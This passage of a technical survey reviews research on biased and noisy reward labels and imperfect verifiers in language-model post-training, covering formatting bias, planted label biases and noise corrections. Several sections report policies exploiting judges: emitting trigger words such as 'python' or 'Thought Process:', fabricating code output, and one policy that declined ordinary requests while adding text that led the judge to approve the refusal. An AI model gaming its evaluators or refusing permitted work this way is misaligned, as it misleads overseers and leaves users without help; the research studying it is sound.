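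Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested the shortcut explanation more directly. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and tested them on 200 matched pairs for each formatting feature. With the full data, the reward model preferred the bold version in 89.0% of pairs and the list version in 92.5%. After they deleted every training pair containing either feature, which removed 57% of the data, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%. Because the same network had almost no preference without formatted examples, a shortcut explains little of the preference for formatting. Either GPT-4's labels overvalued formatting or the formatted responses were better.

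GPT-4 Turbo rewards formatting for its own sake. When Zhang and colleagues showed it matched pairs of responses, it preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version 76%, counting a tie as half a win. It also preferred responses with emojis, links and exclamation marks at least 80% of the time. This supports label bias, but people did not judge these pairs, so some of the preference may reflect easier reading. The judge's instructions may matter too. UltraFeedback's labels, which come from ratings on four separate criteria, are less strongly linked to formatting than GPT-4's general preferences in AlpacaEval. In UltraFeedback, 3.2% of the preferred responses and 2.6% of the others used bold, compared with 43% and 17% in AlpacaEval.

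### A few hundred planted pairs

To isolate the effect of labels, Zhang and colleagues started from the data without formatted responses and added pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, always labeling the response with the feature as preferred. The table gives the share of matched test pairs in which the reward model preferred the formatted version.

| Planted share of the data | Bold wins, after planting bold | Lists win, after planting lists |
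|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A share of 0.70% is about 500 pairs. Randomly reversing that share of labels would multiply each preference's distance from an even split by 0.986, a change too small to notice. The planted labels had a large effect because they all favored the same feature and no other pair contained it. In an ordinary dataset, formatted responses sometimes lose, and those labels would counteract the planted ones, so real datasets may be harder to bias.

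The researchers also argue that deleting formatted responses doesn't fully remove the bias, because the reward model trained without planted pairs still preferred bold in 57.5% of cases. That remaining preference may be due to chance, since the standard error with 200 test pairs is about 3.5 points and apparently the same deletion gave 49.0% in their other experiment.

### Counterfactual examples as a correction

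Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted preferences by fine-tuning the reward models on new training pairs. To make these, they took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the same winner. They also included ordinary examples to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't overvalued those two features, so the correction made them value the features less than people do. The new labels always go against the feature, so they deliberately add a bias in the opposite direction. They help only when the original bias is real, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

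Averaged over the five features, the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but total disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The correction removed about half of the consistent bias but slightly increased the errors that favored neither version overall. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train policies on the corrected reward models, so their results cover only the step from labels to reward.

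### Online and offline training

To test whether the bias reached policies, Zhang and colleagues first ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used bold and lists in many of its answers, with four reward models as labelers. Every policy used more bold and more lists than before, even the one whose reward model had no planted pairs. That reward model had almost no preference for lists in matched pairs, so label bias toward lists can't explain that policy's increase in lists. The responses with lists probably scored higher for other reasons, perhaps because they were more complete. The covariance formula implies that a feature can become more common even if it isn't rewarded itself.

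A second experiment compared training methods, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that used bold in only 0.37% of its responses. The reward model had been trained on planted bold and list pairs. In offline DPO, the reward model labeled responses to 60,000 prompts once, and the policy trained on all of them. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three sets and drew fresh responses from the updated policy for each set, so both methods used the reward model equally often. The experiment also included PPO, which samples from the current policy throughout training.

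| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Accuracy on GSM8K math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The online methods, iterative DPO and PPO, increased bold far more than offline DPO did. One reason is that the starting model almost never wrote bold text. If it uses bold in 0.37% of responses and produces five per prompt, only about 2% of prompts have a bold response for the reward model to choose. Online training draws new samples as bold becomes more common.

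The online methods also applied more optimization pressure. Iterative DPO used the latest policy as the new reference policy in each round, so the KL penalty no longer counted the changes from earlier rounds. If each round reached its exact solution at pressure β, three rounds would equal one round at 3β. PPO started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of pressure. More data alone doesn't explain the difference, because the first round of iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as offline DPO with 60,000.

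The planted labels were probably not necessary for this outcome. Other researchers had trained a policy from the same starting model, using iterative DPO and a reward model fitted to a larger set of ordinary preferences, and that policy used bold in 41.5% of its responses. Zhang and colleagues report online runs only for reward models with planted pairs, so they have no control showing how much bold a policy trained with their unplanted reward model would have used.

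Formatting and measured quality rose together, which makes the harm hard to judge. The AlpacaEval score adjusts for length but not for formatting, and its judge is GPT-4, which favors formatting. Some of the higher win rate may therefore reflect the same bias rather than better answers. Accuracy on math problems, which doesn't depend on a judge, improved with iterative DPO but fell with PPO.

### When the judge's instructions discourage the bias

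A developer might try to prevent bias by telling the judge what to value. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested labels produced under such instructions. The researchers used the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. They derived 329 separately scored behaviors from it and used 89 of them in the experiments. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored responses on these behaviors and ranked the same responses according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted a reward to each model's rankings as a weighted sum of the scores.

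The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three judges had the same constitution. Gemma's rankings thus rewarded behavior that its instructions discouraged.

Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy probably doesn't reflect real merit. In the sycophancy test, a user asks for feedback on a text and says whether they like it, which doesn't affect the text's quality. To score sycophancy, the grader compared the response with new responses to the same request without the user's opinion, so it wasn't scoring agreement alone. The fitted reward also accounts for the other scored behaviors, such as excessively soft feedback. The fit is less prone to shortcuts than a neural network, but it could still credit the wrong behavior if scores are noisy or closely related. Gemma produced both the scores and the rankings, so one misreading could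 affect both. Label bias is the most likely explanation, and matched pairs would test it more directly.

The researchers then trained policies by fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. They measured the gap between a policy's ratings of the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. Stronger penalties on sycophancy reduced this gap in all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. Some of the gap remained, partly because grading errors can give a sycophantic response a low sycophancy score.

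Gaebler and colleagues also planted a bias, as Ferrara and colleagues did with names in signatures. In their task, a model recommends one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggest a gender. With probability *q*, the researchers reversed each label that went against gender stereotypes, and they left the others unchanged. As *q* rose, policies trained with neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also recommended more stereotypical movies, although the planted labels concerned only jobs. Only the labels differed between conditions, so the increase must come from label bias.

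Policies trained with the weighted-sum reward changed little as *q* rose. One item in the reward measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits, so the reward has almost no way to represent a preference for stereotypes. If the list of behaviors had an item for stereotypical recommendations, the fit could learn the bias from the labels, although a developer would then see that item's weight and could change it.

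### Small judges trained by a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, removed label bias by using the same gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, to label the small judges' training data and to evaluate the final policies. The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, then used the fine-tuned models as judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Any difference between the small judges and the gold judge therefore comes from imperfect learning.

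Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, and others didn't. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got near-maximum scores from that judge, while its scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges produced a higher peak in the gold scores and delayed the decline, but none prevented it, even at 14 billion parameters. A KL penalty didn't help at any of the four weights tested, up to 0.1. Because the gold scores fell, better answers can't explain the small judges' high scores, so the policies had learned to exploit those judges. Liu and colleagues don't identify which features of the answers caused the gap between the two scores.

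Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set didn't predict these outcomes. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
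| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the policies trained with it received far higher gold scores. Two 4-billion-parameter judges with nearly equal agreement had opposite results. In a smaller test with pairwise comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter judge disagreed with the gold judge on 10% of pairs without reasoning and on about 5% with reasoning. The gold judge's rating of the policy again fell when the training judge did not use reasoning and rose when it did.

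Reasoning didn't lead to better answers, however. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the policies, they found that it declined ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such responses. GPT-4.1 also favored this policy's outputs on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where they won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons.

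The small reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and they probably learned some of its weaknesses too. The policies trained with them then exploited errors that they shared with the gold judge, which the gold judge couldn't detect. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored better with the gold judge, but only human inspection revealed that their answers were useless. Evaluating the policies with GPT-4.1, a different language model, didn't reveal this either, because it had the same weakness.

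### Reward bias substitution

Correcting a bias can lead the policy to exploit another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They classify corrections by whether the trained policy's true reward rises and whether other unwanted features shift. A successful correction raises the true reward without shifting other unwanted features. If the true reward falls with no such shift, the developer has overcorrected. In harmful substitution, the true reward falls and another unwanted feature shifts. A correction can also raise the true reward while shifting another unwanted feature.

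In the length-penalty experiment, the policy's answers became shorter but more confident and less accurate, which is an example of harmful substitution. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

A small example shows how removing one preference can expose another. Suppose length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.5. The reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. Training at optimization pressure β shifts the average of each feature by β times its covariance with the reward:

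| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence | +0.75β | 0 |
| 0.5 × confidence | −0.25β | +0.5β |

Before the correction, confidence doesn't change, because the reward for length pushes it down exactly as much as the reward for confidence pushes it up. A developer who tests only the trained policy would see no problem with confidence. Once the correction removes the preference for length exactly, nothing offsets the existing bias toward confidence, so confidence rises.

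Substitution of this kind happens only if the two features are correlated in the policy's responses and the reward still favors the second. However, if the correction overshoots and penalizes length, confidence rises even if it isn't rewarded. When the features are uncorrelated, removing the length reward doesn't change the shift in confidence at a fixed β. But a developer who holds the KL divergence fixed would have to raise β by a factor of about 2.2 in this example, and the shift in confidence would grow by the same factor. Lamparth and colleagues also found that length and sycophancy are linked in the responses of eight language models, so a correction for length could plausibly affect sycophancy.

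The penalty experiment doesn't show why the reward model favored confident answers, if it did. The lower accuracy on open-ended questions makes it unlikely that confident answers were actually better, but the preference could still have come from biased labels or from a shortcut the reward model learned. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the shorter answers, which leave less room to work through a question.

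Other corrections may have similar side effects. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that scores formatting separately from quality. This brought its preference for bold text and lists close to 50% on matched pairs without much loss on RewardBench. They used the reward model to rank existing models but didn't train a policy on it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two reference policies.

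## Random and systematic errors compared in reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts

Some training uses a judge's verdicts instead of preference pairs. The policy answers a prompt, the judge marks the answer right or wrong, and that verdict is the reward. Researchers call the judge a verifier. It may be a language model, a program that compares the answer with an answer key, or a set of tests for code.

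Most of this work uses GRPO or a close variant. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every response in a group gets the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

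The number of errors a verifier makes depends on what the policy produces, whereas the number in a fixed set of preference pairs does not. If a verifier wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain word, it might make this mistake on 1% of outputs at the start of training and on nearly all of them at the end. As in preference training, random errors shrink the signal by a constant factor, and a feature spreads when it correlates with the reward. But an error rate measured before training is even less informative here, because training can change it.

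### Random errors and the speed of learning

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> and ρ<sup>−</sup> be the rates of these two errors. If the errors are random, a correct response earns 1−ρ<sup>−</sup> on average and a wrong one earns ρ<sup>+</sup>. The difference is the signal left for training:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

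Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. When both rates equal ε, it is 1−2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink preferences.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes under GRPO. For very small training steps and no KL penalty, with η as the learning rate and σ(*p*) as the standard deviation of the rewards,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

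If *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear during training. If it is negative, they come to dominate, and if it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as *J* went from positive to negative.

They conclude that random errors affect the speed of learning but not where it ends, and estimate that training at *J* = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The estimate is right only while the policy answers about half the questions correctly. With a perfect verifier, σ(*p*) shrinks as the policy improves, and dividing by it keeps the updates large, but random errors prevent σ(*p*) from shrinking. If both error rates are 25%, the formula implies that lowering the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as many steps as with correct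 verdicts, and lowering it from 50% to 1% takes about 5 times as many.

Which kind of error does more harm may depend on how good the policy is. A policy that is usually wrong encounters more false positives and fewer false negatives than one that is usually right. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the policy failed most tasks. Gupta and Joshi note that it scored 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, at the same *J* of 0.3. Without errors it scored 20.8.

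El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The log-odds of a correct answer then equal those of the reference policy plus β*J*/σ, where β is the optimization pressure. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and the verifier makes each kind of error 20% of the time. Accuracy settles at about 78% when β = 1 and about 94% when β = 2, whereas with correct verdicts it would approach 100% even at β = 1. Raising β further can close this gap, but training for more steps can't.

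### Disagreement over how much error is harmless

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% when no verdicts were reversed. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

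How the errors are spread also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing individual verdicts may do more harm because it creates differences within groups that should have none. If all the responses in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves all the advantages at zero, while reversing one verdict penalizes a correct response.

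In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier claims of successful training on data in which every reference answer was wrong. They found that some of those answers were correct. With truly wrong answers, the trained model did 8–10% worse on math benchmarks than one trained on clean data, and real annotation errors in database queries lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Gupta and Joshi point out that the wrong reference answers were mistakes that the model itself tends to make, not random flips.

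Even so, the theory predicts a larger loss. A verifier with a wrong reference answer for every question rejects every correct response, so *J* is zero or negative and accuracy shouldn't improve. Other experiments show that a model can improve without useful rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the score of a Qwen math model on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model could reconstruct 55% of the problems from the first part of their text, so it may have seen the benchmark before. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, some reports of high tolerance may reflect what the model already knew.

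*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports an optimistic view of judges that check answers against a list of criteria. It tests whether a judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts the quality of the trained policy, but not which errors cause which outcomes. In the earlier experiments with small judges, similar levels of agreement sometimes led to opposite results.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

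Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always tell whether an answer was right. Training ran for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each problem. In each run, they planted one kind of error in the verifier. The table gives the share of new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt.

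| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
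| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by between 4 and 14 points. "Delay" therefore understates the effect on OLMo when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, although longer training might have closed the gap.

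Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning rather than preventing it, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers and gave almost no signal. Accuracy improved once Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. But if a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the policy can't avoid the false negatives, and training can't improve it there.

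Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted near-misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy began its answers with the word and otherwise reasoned much as before, but the rewards left it little to learn from.

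With "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code as well as the word itself. It could not run the code, so it invented the output. For the example above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier rewarded these answers, and the policy lost its ability to do the arithmetic. The same three outcomes (delay, plateau and collapse) appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and, for the smaller models, across three random seeds.

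### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

Whether a rewarded feature leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on how good the answers with that feature are. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*, the feature that sets off the false positive:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and *A*<sup>*</sup> is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than the policy's average answer to the same problems.

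To test the idea, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's outputs. For each phrase, they trained OLMo with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. These four runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
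| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The two phrases whose conditional advantage was positive became more common and produced plateaus. The last two had nearly the same negative conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. "Let me verify" was rarer and faded as the policy learned to answer correctly. "Reason step by" was common enough for the reward to reinforce it, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

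Advantages average to zero within each group, so multiplying the conditional advantage by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between the trigger and the true advantage. The same kind of quantity determines how preference training changes a behavior. Gupta and Joshi find that the loss of accuracy in these runs follows this product.

The starting error rate depends only on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. One verifier accepted every answer containing "reason step by", and another accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The first began with fewer errors, but OLMo reached 2% accuracy when trained with it and 87% when trained with the second.

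The near-miss experiment shows the same thing. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the starting error rate but reduced final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other models did not affect it. But near-misses, which only caused plateaus in the other models, made its accuracy collapse at most thresholds. Perhaps it could already produce nearly correct answers, so its accuracy had further to fall.

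### Exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some triggers are hard for the policy to produce reliably. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers only within a certain range of lengths, the policy rarely managed to target that range, and most runs were only delayed. Wider ranges were easier to exploit and led to more plateauing.

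A trigger can also fail to spread if the verifier rewards it only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time, training slowed sharply but didn't collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal. Correct answers always earned the reward, so trying to answer correctly probably earned more reward on average than using the trigger once the policy succeeded often enough.

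Language models used as judges make exploitable errors even when no one plants them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges sometimes approve a response that is only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on math problems, and most of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. In a further study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two.

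### False positives in a real test suite

A verifier can have many systematic false positives that the policy doesn't learn to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time, so the errors are systematic. Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

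The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used an extended set with about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. Both groups were then scored on new tasks with the extended tests.

The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewarded answers that failed the extended tests didn't grow during training or when training continued to 800 steps.

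About 48% of these false positives were truly wrong programs, and the rest came from faults in the extended tests and similar causes. The wrong programs had little in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching a general way to pass the tests.

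Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results for where false positives occurred. The study leaves open whether larger models or longer training would find a trigger that works across tasks.

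### When accepted errors spread, and when they help

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when accepted errors grow relative to correct answers. They assume plain gradient ascent on the verifier's reward, without GRPO's normalization, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let *G* be the correct responses, *H* the wrong ones that the verifier accepts and *N* the rejected ones. Let *s* be the gradient of the log-probability of each group, and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. That share grows exactly when

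$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with *q*, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses.

In the simplest case, a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, one of each kind, and can adjust each one separately. The condition then reduces to *q* > ½, so the accepted error gains on the correct response only if the error is already more common.

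In the same case, accepting a wrong response can speed up learning. Suppose the policy gives the correct response 10% of the time, a wrong response that the judge accepts 5% of the time, and a wrong response that the judge rejects 85% of the time. A small training step on the faulty verdicts then raises accuracy about 19% faster than the same step on correct verdicts. The undeserved reward raises the average reward that each response is compared with, so training pushes harder against the common wrong response. If the two wrong responses each appeared 45% of the time, the same mistake would halve the rate at which accuracy improves.

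*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that such errors exist for policy-gradient training in general. It sorts reward errors into harmful ones, benign ones with negligible effect, and beneficial ones that make the true reward rise faster than training on the true reward itself would. It also criticizes ranking reward models by accuracy, which counts all mistakes as equally harmful. These results describe how fast the true reward rises, so an error that helps early in training could still hurt later, when the policy produces different responses.

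### Noise-corrected GRPO

If a developer knows both error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues' method can correct the reward. They replace each verdict *r̃* with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

When errors are random, the corrected reward *r̂* equals the true reward on average. rDPO corrects preference pairs using the same idea. But ordinary GRPO cancels the correction, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The researchers therefore use either Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, or GRPO with an estimate of the standard deviation that correct verdicts would give.

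They tested it on grade-school math problems with Dr. GRPO, first adding random errors to correct verdicts and then using verdicts converted from the scores of a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM. On a labeled sample, this model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

| Verdicts | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
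|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 40% false positives, 50% false negatives | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in every case, and in one it beat training without errors, which the researchers attribute to a regularizing effect. But in Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction only divides every advantage by *J*. With a KL penalty, this is equivalent to raising the optimization pressure by a factor of 1/*J*, so a developer might get much of the benefit by tuning β.

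The correction assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose that 5% of wrong answers start with "python", and the verifier accepts those but no other wrong answers. The corrected reward is 1 for every accepted answer and −0.05 for every rejected one. Wrong answers that start with "python" get the same reward as correct ones, so the policy still learns to write them. As more wrong answers start with "python", ρ<sup>+</sup> approaches 1, and the correction divides by a number close to zero.

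*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction and a second one that stays more stable under heavy noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, the second needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. This correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, so a correction can help with some systematic errors. But it failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers even when given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on exploitable false positives.

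### Adding correct verdicts

Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's record can't reveal accepted errors, because training would produce the same prompts, responses and verdicts whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers. The researchers instead check a sample of accepted responses for correctness and use the results to adjust the training direction. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The method works only if the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure toward errors.

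Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When they did this once every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Training with the "python" trigger still collapsed, and preventing this required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the policy's answers. The policy came to produce it alongside correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and the policy learned arithmetic only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

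## Telling the two kinds of error apart in a small judge's labels

Egashira and colleagues knew which errors their verifier made because they had introduced those errors deliberately. A developer who labels preference pairs with a small, cheap language model has no record of the model's errors, and the usual quality checks don't provide one.

### What accuracy and agreement leave out

In the earlier two-judge example, Judge R made random errors and Judge S favored long answers, but both chose the wrong response in 20% of the pairs where only one response was correct. Cohen's κ, which corrects a judge's accuracy for chance agreement, doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0.6 for both if the correct response appears equally often in each position.

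Choosing judges by how often they agree can even favor biased ones. Two independent judges like R would agree on 68% of those pairs and two like S on 81%, because judges with the same bias make many of the same mistakes.

Real judges with equal accuracy also differ in their biases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The table shows six of the smaller judges and one large one. MT-Bench compares the judge's verdicts with expert human votes, leaving out ties, and JudgeBench uses pairs with an objectively correct answer. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. The last column is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses.

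| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Position bias | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 69.6% | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 73.8% | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 0.041 | 0.007 |
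| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini agree with people equally often on MT-Bench, but Qwen's position bias is four times as large. Of the six small judges, GPT-5.4-mini agrees with people least often and has the smallest position bias.

### Asking again, in both orders

To measure inconsistency, the developer takes a few hundred pairs of responses and has the judge label each one several times, using the same wording and temperature as the real labeling run. (Temperature sets how much randomness is in the model's choice of words.) The developer then repeats this with the responses in each pair in the opposite order.

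Suppose the judge departs from its usual verdict with the same probability *f* on every pair. If it judges each pair twice, its two answers differ with probability 2*f*(1−*f*). If the answers differ on 10% of pairs, *f* is about 5%, so random error reverses about 5% of labels when the judge answers only once.

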